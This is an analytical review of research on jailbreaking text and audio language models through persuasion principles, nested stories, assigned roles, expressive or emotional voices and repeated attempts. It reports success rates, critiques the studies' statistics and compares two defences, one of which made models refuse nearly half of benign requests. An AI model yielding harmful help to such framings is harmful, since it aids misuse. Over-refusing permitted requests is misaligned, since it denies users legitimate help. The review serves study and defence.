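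The insult controls also varied. In the control for unity, the user complains that few people understand them, and compliance was 2.1%, compared with 18.8% for the plain request. In the printed reply, the model comforts the user for having a hard time. Calling the model "family" may therefore have worked partly by making the user sound less distressed.

The 33.3% baseline is an average over seven fairly arbitrary wordings. With 28,000 conversations, Meincke and colleagues measured the rates for 28 prompts very precisely, but those prompts provide only 14 comparisons between wording with a persuasion principle and wording without it. They acknowledge that small wording changes could alter the effects, and they warn against ranking the principles. The judge model scored replies only on whether they explained how to make the drug, so a confident answer with wrong chemistry would count as compliance.

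In another 70,000 conversations, which tested three more insults and two more drugs, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 39 in the main experiment. Commitment had the most reliable effect, and the order of the other principles varied by request. In a pilot on the larger GPT-4o, Meincke and colleagues set aside 22 of 49 combinations of principle and request because the model either always complied with the control or never complied at all. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Averaged over all 49, the gain would be about 6 points at most.

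Meincke and colleagues call this behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it closely mimics human motivation and behaviour. They propose a statistical cause. In human writing, a credential often comes before deference and a compliment before cooperation, so a model that learned from such writing becomes more likely to produce compliant words after the same cues. They don't claim that the model feels flattered or hurried. The resemblance to humans is also loose. The experiment had no human participants, and they say its effects were about ten times the size of those typical in social science.

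### The same principles on reasoning models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues repeated their work on newer models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published in *PNAS* in May 2026. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which can reason in writing before they reply. They dropped the insult and asked about six regulated substances, with 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in all. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

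Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment again had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Unity raised it from 23% to 45% and social proof from 57% to 76%, while authority, liking, reciprocity and scarcity each raised it by 7 to 10 points. The average gain was 16 points, or about 12 with commitment excluded.

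These percentages include partial answers. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models counted as complying if they helped in some capacity, such as by naming ingredients but withholding quantities and temperatures. The researchers also chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it means the 16 points apply to borderline requests. Persuasion might have no effect on requests that models always refuse, like the chemical-weapon request that ChatGPT's voice mode refused even inside Shen and colleagues' game.

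Meincke and colleagues suggest that the gain shrank partly because the earlier study used an easier request, the insult. The newer models' resistance is a likelier reason, because the earlier gain was almost the same for the drug request alone (38 points) as for the insult. In its reasoning about a flattering prompt, one model wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when newer models detect a tactic, and that they had to make cues such as time pressure less obvious. The 51.3% rate therefore applies to prompts that the researchers had adapted to these models, and the cruder prompts from 2025 would presumably have done worse.

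Some of the new prompts also mix persuasion with role-play. In the printed examples for authority, liking, social proof and unity, both the control and the persuasive version give the model a character to play. A harmless equivalent would cast ChatGPT as a talent show contestant and have either a stranger or the contestant's sister ask for the second verse. The role is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference between them. But the family tie belongs to the character, so the experiment can't show whether a model would respond as much to an appeal addressed to itself.

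### Different models, different weak points

Other groups have found that susceptibility to persuasion varies by model. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) tested Cialdini's principles on several open models. Scarcity and social proof had the most influence overall, and reciprocity had the least. Authority had the least influence on Llama 3 but ranked high for Gemma and Phi-4, while unity had the most influence on DeepSeek.

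*PsychJail* (2026) reports a similar spread in longer conversations with four small open models. Almost no appeal except narrative worked on Gemma-2-9B, while nearly every kind worked on Mistral-7B. Narrative and logical appeals that worked on one model tended to work on others, but appeals to commitment and relationships did not. This is hard to reconcile with the large effect of commitment in both of Meincke and colleagues' studies, though the models and methods differ too much to say which result is the exception. *PsychJail* describes the four patterns as candidate psychological profiles but labels this a conjecture.

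In *The Plot Twist*, Guo, Du and colleagues tested narrative framing by telling models a story partly in pictures that the models had generated. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, a safety classifier marked the reply as unsafe for 88.25% of requests. When the reply also had to be relevant to the original request, the figure fell to 42.00%, so more than half of the unsafe replies did not address what was asked. The gap was wider for an older method that rewrites the request, which scored 86.54% on the open model BAGEL but 20.0% when relevance was required. On another open model, Janus-Pro, Guo and colleagues delivered the story in a single turn, using words alone, pictures alone or both. On one set of harmful requests, the success rates were 74.57%, 72.12% and 85.00%, so adding pictures to the words raised the success rate by about ten points. On a second set, all three rates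 were between 74% and 76%, and the pictures made no visible difference.

### Rival explanations

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which predates all of these experiments, gave the best-known account of why jailbreaks work. It proposed two ways in which safety training can fail. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make refusing look like a failure at the other two. The second is *mismatched generalisation*, which arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. The model may then understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse, such as an encoding that turns every letter into other characters.

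Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the test requests, including all 32 taken or adapted from the developers' own safety testing. When the researchers reversed the instructions in one attack, it no longer produced any forbidden answers, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence. These results are decent evidence for the theory, but they don't rule out others. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were not sufficiently understood.

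Role-play jailbreaks could work because a model's objectives compete or because its safety training didn't cover them. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of "DAN", a widely shared prompt that gave ChatGPT an unrestricted character, to competing objectives, because it gave the model so many instructions about playing the part. But a forbidden request inside a fairy tale may also be unlike anything in the safety training. If so, developers could fix the problem by adding fairy tales to that training. A conflict between objectives would be harder to remove, since developers also want models to be good at fiction, and Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't resolve it.

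More specific explanations make predictions that an experiment can check.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fiction makes the user's intent ambiguous, and training rewards creative help | A believable reason outside fiction should work about as well as a story |
| A role displaces the assistant character that learned to refuse | The choice of character should matter, and a story with no role should do little |
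| The model reproduces human responses to persuasion | Appeals that sway people should work without any story or role |
| An earlier agreement carries over to the next turn | The same words should work better after the model has already done something similar |
| Safeguards miss unfamiliar wording | Odd but unpersuasive wording should also work, until developers train on it |

Several of these explanations could be true together, and the text experiments give each of them some support. Ambiguous intent is consistent with why Zeng and colleagues' logical appeals and false credentials worked, since both supply a respectable reason for asking. It doesn't explain why a 60-second deadline raised GPT-4o mini's rate of insults from 13% to 85%, because a deadline gives no information about the user's purpose.

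The evidence that a role displaces a model's usual character is strongest when the harmful content is an opinion, as in most of Shah and colleagues' successes. It is weaker for instructions, because Shen and colleagues' three stories worked about equally well even though they gave ChatGPT different roles. Counts of answers are also only indirect evidence of such displacement, which depends on the model's internal workings.

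Meincke and colleagues' deadline and family prompts are good evidence that models imitate human responses, since neither prompt needs a plot or gives a reason. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that newer models comply more when the prompt says a survey of people favoured complying, but that a survey of AIs has no effect, which seems to fit this explanation. However, the 2025 social-proof prompts cited the behaviour of other language models, and GPT-4o mini did respond to them. Imitation also does not easily explain why rankings differ between models trained on broadly similar human text.

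Commitment had the largest average effect in both of Meincke and colleagues' studies, which favours the idea that earlier agreement carries over to later requests. But its control had no first turn, so the comparison changes the length of the conversation as well as the earlier agreement. The 2025 scarcity controls help a little, because in those conversations the model had already agreed to help with an unspecified task. It then gave the insult 13.2% of the time, slightly less often than when the user asked for it outright, so a general promise to help did not carry over to the insult. For the drug, however, the model complied 47.9% of the time in the same kind of control, against 0.7% for the plain request. Having the model answer an unrelated question first would be a cleaner test. If commitment does matter, the cause need not resemble a human wish to be consistent, because language models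 tend to continue the pattern of a conversation.

Unfamiliar wording would account for the 99-point gap between two drug prompts that contained no intended persuasion. It would also explain why old jailbreaks stop working, as had most of those that Shen and colleagues read aloud to ChatGPT. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends this idea by hypothesising that techniques that a model resists individually can succeed in combination, because the mixture lies further from anything in its safety training. These studies provide much less evidence about the separate filters around a product. Shah and colleagues deliberately left optional moderation filters off, so a high success rate in their experiment doesn't mean that the same words would get through a voice app that checks its transcripts.

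## Experiments that separate the story from the tone of voice

Shen and colleagues never typed their stories into ChatGPT, so their results can't show whether speaking a story aloud makes it more effective. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on end-to-end audio models. They gave each model the same story as text, in a neutral synthetic voice, and in five expressive voices. Most of the attacks' success came from the story. Expressive voices increased it moderately on one commercial model and hardly at all on the other.

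### A story whose characters tell stories

Yu and colleagues used a jailbreak that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DeepInception*. It asks a model to write a story whose characters invent further stories, several layers deep, with the forbidden task as part of the plot. A harmless version might ask for a radio play about a singer who writes a radio play about another singer, and so on, until the last singer performs a verse that ChatGPT isn't supposed to sing. The model writes the story but doesn't play a character, so the prompt uses a fictional framing without assigning a role.

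Xuan Li and colleagues took the idea for the nested story from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks for wrong answers, and 65% were willing to give shocks that could have been dangerous. Li and colleagues stress that the experimenter led the volunteers on gradually with arguments and explanations, and they built the nested story to lead a model on in the same way. They describe the model as hypnotised into a "relaxed" state, but their evidence is the model's answers, which would look the same if it were simply continuing a piece of fiction.

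Their scores appear to be average marks on a five-point scale, not success rates. Many failed attacks in the same table score exactly 20.0% and none scores lower, which fits a scale where a complete failure earns one point out of five. If so, GPT-4o's 46.4% means an average mark of 2.3, and its closeness to the 44.4% success rate that Yu and colleagues found for the typed story is a coincidence. On a second set of requests, the nested story scored between 21.6% and 22.8% on five models, barely above the 20% minimum. Scores on that set rose to between 31% and 70% when another language model asked follow-up questions.

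### Five ways to read it aloud

Yu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model from Alibaba. They took harmful requests from three public collections: 520 from AdvBench, 300 from JailbreakBench and 100 from MaliciousInstruct. They produced the speech with an OpenAI model that accepts written directions on how to speak.

They based the five delivery styles on research into how people respond to voices.

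| Style | Sound | Intended impression |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative demand | Low, steady and firm | Confidence and dominance |
| Affiliative persuasion | Soft, with some variation in pitch | Warmth and trust |
| Urgent directive | Fast and clipped | An important task with little time |
| Emotive suggestion | Calm and full of feeling | An appeal to empathy |
| Social bonding appeal | Playful and relaxed | Friendship |

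Most of these come from work by the psychologist Joshua Guyer and his colleagues on how pitch, speed and intonation make a speaker sound confident and so more persuasive. Yu and colleagues also cite the "media equation", a theory that people treat computers as social beings. They apply it in reverse, supposing that a model trained on human speech will respond to a human voice as a person would. None of this research concerned language models, so it explains why they chose the five styles but doesn't show that the styles work for the reasons given.

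The directions for each style also specified an accent, so a difference between two styles might come from the accent. For example, the urgent voice could have a New York accent and the playful one a Californian or Australian accent. Yu and colleagues do not report checking that the speech model read exactly the same words in every style.

GPT-4o judged the answers and was instructed to count any content that broke the policy, even if it was presented as fiction. Under this rule, a fictional framing doesn't exempt a dangerous answer, but a long nested story can easily count as a violation, since one bad passage is enough.

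### What the story adds and what the voice adds

These are the success rates for the nested story on AdvBench.

| Model | Typed | Neutral voice | Best of the five styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4% | 48.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.2% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.9% | 56.2% | 84.6% |

On GPT-4o, moving from text to the best voice style raised the success rate by 13.5 points, or 70 of the 520 requests. On Gemini, it added 2.5 points, or 13 requests. The last column slightly overstates the effect of voice, because Yu and colleagues picked the best style after seeing the results. The five styles averaged 55.7% on GPT-4o and 87.1% on Gemini.

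Qwen did worse with speech because its output often broke down, not because it refused more. When Yu and colleagues examined its failures, 43.0% stopped long before finishing the answer, 34.9% repeated a sentence or two indefinitely, 9.1% did both, and only 13.1% were real refusals. They blame the model's small size but didn't test a larger version. The garbled output also makes Qwen's rise from 56.2% to 84.6% hard to interpret. An expressive voice might have weakened its refusals or just been easier for the model to process, and they don't break the failures down by style.

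To measure the story's effect, researchers must test the same spoken requests without it. Yu and colleagues did this with JailbreakBench, using a neutral voice and an urgent one.

| Model | Plain request, neutral voice | Plain request, urgent voice | Story, neutral voice | Story, five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1.0% | 1.6% | 47.3% | 56.3–66.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.3% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 84.0–88.3% |

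In the neutral voice, the story raised the success rate by 46 percentage points on GPT-4o and 84 points on Gemini. Urgency without a story added about one point or less. If Yu and colleagues used all 300 requests, that gain is roughly two more answers from GPT-4o and four more from Gemini, and rerunning the test could easily change either number. In a separate check, GPT-4o answered 5% of plain requests when they were typed and 6% when they were spoken in either a neutral or an authoritative voice.

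Yu and colleagues interpret these small differences in two incompatible ways. In the main text they say the urgent voice raises success by "up to 30%", the relative change from 4.3% to 5.6%, and conclude that delivery alone can work as an attack. In the appendix they say that tone alone is "insufficient to overcome the strong alignment filters" of these models, a conclusion that fits the data better.

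The voice could still have the same relative effect with and without a story. Without a story, going from 1.0% to 1.6% multiplies GPT-4o's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.6. Inside the story, the five styles multiplied them by 1.4 to 2.2. An effect of this size would hardly matter for a request that the model almost always refuses, but would be noticeable once a story has brought the odds close to even. The counts without a story are too small to test this.

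Averaged over all three request sets, the five styles scored 55.1% on GPT-4o, against 48.1% for the neutral voice. On Gemini, the five styles averaged 87.4% and the neutral voice 87.3%, and the warm, trusting style did slightly worse than the neutral voice. Yu and colleagues say that expressive delivery raises success by 10 to 20 points when averaged across models, but their table shows a gain of 6 to 8 points for each style, and part of that comes from Qwen.

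Their psychological explanation also doesn't easily explain why the results were so similar across styles. On GPT-4o, the averages for the five styles all lay between 53.6% and 56.7%, even though one was stern and another playful. Authority and friendliness might happen to persuade a model equally well. But the same result would appear if any lively reading worked better than a flat one, perhaps because it sounds more like somebody performing a story. An expressive style with no persuasive purpose, such as a sports commentator's, would be a useful control. Meincke and colleagues' text experiments had the same problem, since GPT-4o mini responded strongly to wording that wasn't meant to persuade it.

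### Tables that disagree

Yu and colleagues printed a second, shorter comparison of text, neutral speech and styled speech on AdvBench, and it doesn't match their full results.

| Model | Neutral voice, full results | Neutral voice, short comparison | Authoritative voice, full results | Authoritative voice, short comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 48.1% | 48.6% | 53.7% | 57.9% |
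| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0% | 88.0% | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.2% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 84.6% |

The short comparison labels its styled column "authoritative", but the column gives the results of the best style for each model. For GPT-4o and Qwen, that style was "assertive clarity", which is not among the five styles listed in the paper's method description. The name probably refers to the urgent style, the only one of the five without a column in the full results.

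The biggest discrepancy is in Qwen's neutral rate. The 80.3% in the short comparison equals Qwen's average best-style score over the three request sets, and Gemini's 88.0% equals its neutral rate on JailbreakBench, so both look like copying errors. Depending on which Qwen figure is correct, the best voice added either 4 or 28 points to neutral speech. GPT-4o's two reported neutral rates differ by only half a point, so the estimate of 9 or 10 points added by its best style on AdvBench is more reliable.

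Gemini's results on MaliciousInstruct conflict too. Yu and colleagues report a "drastic" jump from 73% for the typed story to 86% for the best voice, but their full results put the best voice at 92% and the neutral voice at 90%. Whichever figure is right, an expressive voice added at most two points to a neutral one. Most of the gain on this set seems to have come from speaking the story at all, whereas on AdvBench the attack succeeded slightly less often against Gemini with neutral speech than with text.

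### The 98.26% headline

The paper's abstract reports a 98.26% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the version published in March 2026, Yu and colleagues attribute this rate to the "narrative format" and say it "substantially exceeds text-only baselines", but the figure comes from neither the nested story nor a comparison with text.

Yu and colleagues experimented with AdvWave, an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a request and tries again. They gave it 30 rounds for each combination of model and request set. In the original version, a standard synthetic voice read out every attempt. Their version carried the highest-scoring delivery style from each round into the next. The original reached a success rate of 89.61% on AdvBench, and the expressive voices raised it by less than nine points.

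Even this gain might not come entirely from the voice. The program revises its wording in response to the model's answers, so two runs that get different answers can end up with different words. This experiment therefore compares two searches, whereas the nested-story experiment kept the text the same. Yu and colleagues say both versions had the same budget, but they don't explain how one could compare several styles in a round without extra attempts.

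The other AdvWave results were mostly similar. The styled version scored 6 to 9 points higher than the original on GPT-4o and 4 to 9 points higher on Gemini. On Qwen, it scored 14 points higher on one set and 18 on another, but 7 points lower on JailbreakBench. That last result contradicts Yu and colleagues' claim that the styled version "consistently" beat the original.

### Human speakers and another synthetic voice

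These results all depend on one speech model, which might have its own quirks. Yu and colleagues therefore had people record 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests, using the same story and directions. They also had Google's speech model read another 50.

| Test | Model | Typed | Plain voice | Authoritative voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 20 requests | GPT-4o | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Human, 20 requests | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | 12 | 14 |
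| Google's speech model, 50 requests | GPT-4o | 23 | 22 | 27 |
| Google's speech model, 50 requests | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38 | 38 | 39 |

The authoritative voice came first in every row, but in the human test it beat the plain voice by just two answers on each model. Yu and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't an artefact of synthetic speech. The human recordings show that the spoken story works without a synthetic voice, but twenty requests are too few to show that a commanding human voice makes it work better.

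The typed results vary more than the results for different voices. With Gemini, the typed story succeeded on 86% of AdvBench requests in the main experiment but on only 60% of these 20. A random draw of 20 would rarely produce a gap that large, so something else may have changed between the tests, such as the model behind the API. Comparisons within each row are still useful, but the percentages aren't comparable with those of the main experiment.

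### Emotional words and emotional voices

*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied delivery without a story. GPT-4 first rewrites a harmful request as a sad, angry or happy person might say it. A speech model then reads it aloud in a voice with a chosen emotion, age and gender. Seven emotions, five age groups and two genders make 70 combinations, and the researchers trained a small program to predict which would work best for each request.

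They tested four open models with 50 AdvBench requests, allowing three attempts at each, and added the parts of the method one at a time. The last row is the unweighted average of the four models.

| Model | Plain spoken request | Emotional wording added | Random voice style added | Style chosen by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.0% | 15.3% | 17.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 22.2% |
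| MERaLiON | 4.0% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 37.8% |
| Ultravox | 4.0% | 5.4% | 14.8% | 16.9% |
| Average | 4.5% | 12.1% | 19.2% | 26.9% |

Each part added between 7 and 8 percentage points on average. The emotional wording had a similar effect in typed requests, raising the average from 0.9% to 8.7%. The voice styles added about 2 or 3 points on the two Qwen models but 15 on MERaLiON. The emotion that the program selects determines both the wording and the sound, so the final gain can't be attributed to the voice alone.

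Hongyi Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to add emotion to each request and also to make it a more complex sentence, phrased as a question. They acknowledge that the rewritten requests hid their intent better, so some of the gain from "emotional" wording may come from the same kind of softening that complicated Zeng and colleagues' persuasion experiment.

In a separate test, Hongyi Li and colleagues kept the original words and changed only the emotion in the voice, which raised the success rate by an average of 9.1 points. Ultravox was especially sensitive, with rates 4.6 to 6.8 times as high as with unmodified speech. This is surprising because Billa found that Ultravox behaved almost exactly like a cascade when sorting news stories, though his task gave it little reason to use tone. Li and colleagues suggest that Ultravox is better at recognising emotion. They also note that, under the full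 method, it often promised to help without giving any harmful content.

Elderly voices also had success rates 13.3 points higher on average than children's voices, and male voices had rates 8.3 points higher than female ones. The researchers propose that models are more vulnerable to lower-pitched voices. Shen and colleagues found no difference between voices, but they were almost certainly testing a cascade.

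The gains were smaller on commercial models. With styles selected for Qwen2-Audio, the full method added between 2.1 and 9.5 points on GPT-4o, depending on the attack it was combined with. Those gains include the effect of the rewritten words, so the voice's share is unknown.

### The same words in six emotions

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, isolated the voice more carefully by keeping the words and the speaker constant. They used a speech model to read all 520 AdvBench requests aloud, once neutrally and then in anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, with each emotion at low, medium and high intensity. This produced 8,320 recordings. At least three people listened to each recording, and the researchers remade it unless all the listeners agreed on the emotion and its intensity.

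They tested ten models with no story or other framing, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer followed the request and was unsafe. This table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | Typed | Neutral voice | Five emotions, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.96% | 0.19% | 0.13–0.38% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.31% | 1.54% | 1.15–2.76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.35% | 3.08% | 2.76–4.81% |
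| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.15% | 3.27% | 3.14–8.01% |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.65% | 34.23% | 21.73–32.18% |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.46% | 72.88% | 70.77–81.03% |

For Gemini 2.0 Flash, this agrees well with Yu and colleagues' test of plain requests, in which an urgent voice raised the rate from 4.3% to 5.6%. The two groups used different speech models and requests, but both found that Gemini answered very few plain requests and that tone changed the rate by no more than about two points. These small effects are consistent with *VoxSafeBench (2026)*, which describes a "strong lexical dominance" in current audio models, meaning that they rely far more on words than on tone.

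MiniCPM-o is an exception. Mild anger produced unsafe answers to 18 requests (3.5%), about the same as a neutral voice, but intense anger produced unsafe answers to 88 (16.9%). The words were the same and there was no story, so tone alone can weaken refusals in at least one model.

Emotion could also make a model safer. SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT, two of the ten models, gave more unsafe answers to the neutral voice than to any emotional one. The most effective emotion was disgust for both Gemini models that Feng and colleagues tested, sadness for Qwen2-Audio and anger for MiniCPM-o. *StyleBreak*'s program learned to avoid angry and disgusted styles and to choose surprised and happy ones more often. These conflicting rankings give little support to the idea that models respond to particular emotions as people do.

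Feng and colleagues also report that most models were least safe at medium emotional intensity, and infer that natural-sounding emotion is riskier than exaggerated emotion. But medium intensity produced the highest rate of unsafe answers in only five of the ten models, and they looked only at each model's worst emotion. Qwen2-Audio gave 18 unsafe answers at medium intensity, 12 at low and 13 at high.

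### A much larger effect on one model

In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (July 2026), Qian and Li reach a very different result for Qwen2-Audio. They also kept the words fixed and used no story. They took 95 requests from AdvBench and another public set and counted how many the model answered harmfully in each of six deliveries.

| Delivery | Requests answered, of 95 | Words per minute |
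|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 150 |
| Panic | 38 | 185 |
| Anger | 35 | 175 |
| Fast | 32 | 235 |
| Commanding, in a different voice | 29 | 140 |
| Whisper | 28 | 120 |

Each row is one attempt per request, so extra attempts can't explain the rise from 4 to 38. Feng and colleagues kept the wording fixed on what appears to be the same model and found unsafe answers to 1.2% of angry requests, compared with 37% here. *StyleBreak*'s random voice styles added only two points on Qwen2-Audio. The three studies used different judges, and Qian and Li used a commercial speech model from Microsoft, while the other two used the same open one. None of these differences obviously explains a thirtyfold gap. Qian and Li have withheld their recordings and code to prevent misuse, which makes it harder for others to find the cause.

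Their results also suggest that emotion isn't the main factor. Fast speech and whispering worked nearly as well as panic, although one is much quicker than normal speech and the other much slower. Mostly the same requests succeeded each time. Panic drew answers to 38 requests, and the other four deliveries in the same voice added only two more. Qwen2-Audio seems to have refused about 40 requests only when they were spoken normally. Qian and Li raise this possibility, noting that the model's safety training may have included little emotionally intense speech. This is Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation applied to sound instead of wording.

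They conclude that delivery matters far more than emotional wording, because emotional words in a flat voice got answers to 11 requests and neutral words in emotional voices got answers to 44. But the 44 counts every request that succeeded in at least one of the six deliveries. It is fairer to compare a single delivery, and the panicked voice alone got answers to 38 requests, still more than 11. By contrast, *StyleBreak* found that emotional wording added more than a random voice style did on the same model.

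The effect was weaker on GPT-4o. At least one of six deliveries succeeded for 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%), compared with 2.1% for a single neutral attempt. If each attempt had an independent 2.1% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed about 12% of the time, so most of the increase could come from making more attempts rather than from tone.

Qian and Li also had three people read 20 requests in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings (42%) drew a harmful answer. That is close to the 40% they found with synthetic panicked speech, but they report no neutral readings by the same people, so the result doesn't show how much the panic contributed.

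## Benchmarks across many audio models and defences

The studies of stories and tone used different models, requests and judges, so their success rates can't show which framing works best. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, put the same requests to ten open models in several spoken forms and scored all the answers the same way. Giving the model a role worked better than any other form that had a single attempt. It drew harmful answers to 37.6% of requests, compared with 7.1% for plain requests. Two defences reduced that rate, but both made the models refuse many more harmless requests. (Bo-Han Feng, the lead researcher, also led the study that read the same words in six emotions.)

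### One role against twenty voices

The researchers took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench. A language model rewrote each harmful request in three ways, and a speech model read these versions aloud in the neutral voice of a middle-aged man. The speech model also read each original request in 20 different voices. The ten tested models received only the audio. The table illustrates each form with OpenAI's ban on singing and gives the average success rate across the ten models.

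| Form | Harmless illustration | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | The user asks for the second verse | 7.1% |
| Literal jailbreak | The user orders the model to ignore its rules and sing | 17.6% |
| Assigned role | The user casts the model as a contestant who must stay in character and sing | 37.6% |
| Dilution | The user asks for the verse between a cake recipe and the steps for washing hands | 16.5% |
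| Voice variation | The user makes the plain request in 20 voices, and one success is enough | 45.8% |

Feng and colleagues call the third form "narrative framing", but they told the rewriting model to use a role within a scene. This makes it more like Shen and colleagues' game than the nested story that Yu and colleagues used. Feng and colleagues told their judge model to count an answer as a success only if it gave specific, usable help, so a vague or purely fictional answer was a failure. Yu and colleagues' judge counted forbidden content even when the model presented it as fiction.

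The Gemini experiments tested everyday questions only inside a story. The dilution result shows that without a story, these questions helped the attack a little, but less than half as much as a role did.

The 45.8% for voice variation isn't comparable with the other rates because it allows 20 attempts per request, and small chances add up, as with Zeng and colleagues' repeated persuasion prompts. If each recording had an independent 3% chance of success, less than half the rate for a plain request, at least one of the 20 would succeed about 46% of the time, even if no voice were more persuasive than the default one. The recordings also varied in language, along with accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. Only 283 of the 2,000 were in English, so this tested translation as much as delivery style.

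Feng and colleagues also measured how long each attack took. On their hardware, a role prompt took 11.9 seconds per request, including the rewriting, speech synthesis, model's answer and judging, while the 20 voices took 74.8 seconds. A program could have tried six role prompts in that time, but the researchers wrote only one per request, so they can't say how often six would succeed. The gap is wider for a person speaking aloud, because a role prompt lasts about 25 seconds and the 20 recordings total more than two minutes, in ten languages and two genders.

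### Large differences between models

Because each model received 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, the percentages below are also counts.

| Model | Plain | Literal jailbreak | Role | 20 voices | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 7% | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 56% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 0% | 12% | 32% | 18% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2% | 4% | 20% | 53% | 24% |
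| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7% | 9% | 35% | 59% | 12% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 4% | 37% | 44% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 9% | 45% | 24% | 25% |
| MiDashengLM | 13% | 20% | 52% | 60% | 5% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 6% | 46% | 75% | 53% | 10% |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 19% | 74% | 86% | 66% | 1% |

The role raised the success rate on nine of the ten models. The two Voxtral models, from the French company Mistral, account for 43% of all the successes with a role. On the other eight, a role raised the average success rate from 6% to 27%. The literal jailbreak, which orders a model to ignore its rules, had almost no effect outside the Voxtral family, reaching only 7%. On three models, including Qwen3-Omni, a single role prompt succeeded more often than 20 voices did.

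Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3 is the exception. It answered 22 plain requests but only five when a role was added. It may have lost track of the longer prompts. Excessive caution doesn't explain the drop, because the model refused only six harmless requests. MOSS-Audio 4B also has a low rate for roles, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests, which makes its low rate less impressive.

These results may not apply to commercial voice chatbots, which have other safeguards around the model. All the speech was synthetic and had no room noise, and each conversation had a single turn. Shen and colleagues' game worked somewhat better in two turns than in one, so single-turn tests may understate how well these attacks work in longer conversations.

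### What the defences cost

Feng and colleagues tested two defences. The first, VoiceShield, is an input guard, a separate classifier that checks the audio of each request and returns a fixed refusal if it detects harm. The second is a written instruction to the model to refuse to give usable harmful guidance but to answer harmless requests normally, including fictional ones.

| | No defence | Input guard | Defensive instruction |
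|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Literal jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Dilution | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 voices | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Benign requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The guard blocked nearly all the successful literal jailbreaks and more than half of the successful role prompts. It did little against dilution or repeated voices. Feng and colleagues conclude that it doesn't cover the full range of ways to speak a request. It might also have struggled with the nine languages other than English. Even in English, it blocked only about a third of the plain requests that had succeeded, so an attacker with 20 attempts would have a good chance of getting one through.

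The instruction worked better than the guard against everything except the literal jailbreak, but with it the models refused nearly half of the benign requests. For role prompts, replacing the guard with the instruction lowered the success rate by another 6.5 points and raised benign refusals by another 15 points. The researchers didn't test the two together.

The trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests varied widely by model. On MiDashengLM, the instruction cut the success rate of role prompts from 52% to 15%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 5% to 14%. On Voxtral Small, the success rate fell from 86% to 18%, but the number of harmless requests refused rose from one to 51. On Audio Flamingo 3, the instruction prevented only five successful role prompts and added 47 refusals of harmless requests. The instruction also raised the success rate of the dilution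 attack on Voxtral Small from 39% to 50%.

Some of the benign requests mention sensitive subjects. The judge model's instructions give the example of a story whose main character uses heroin. Someone who asks a voice chatbot for recipes and directions would presumably see fewer refusals. But the benign requests came without any added role or story, so the 46.1% doesn't show how often a defended model would refuse a harmless game. That rate matters if people use voice mode for role-play, and neither Feng and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues measured it.

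### Checking the answer instead of the request

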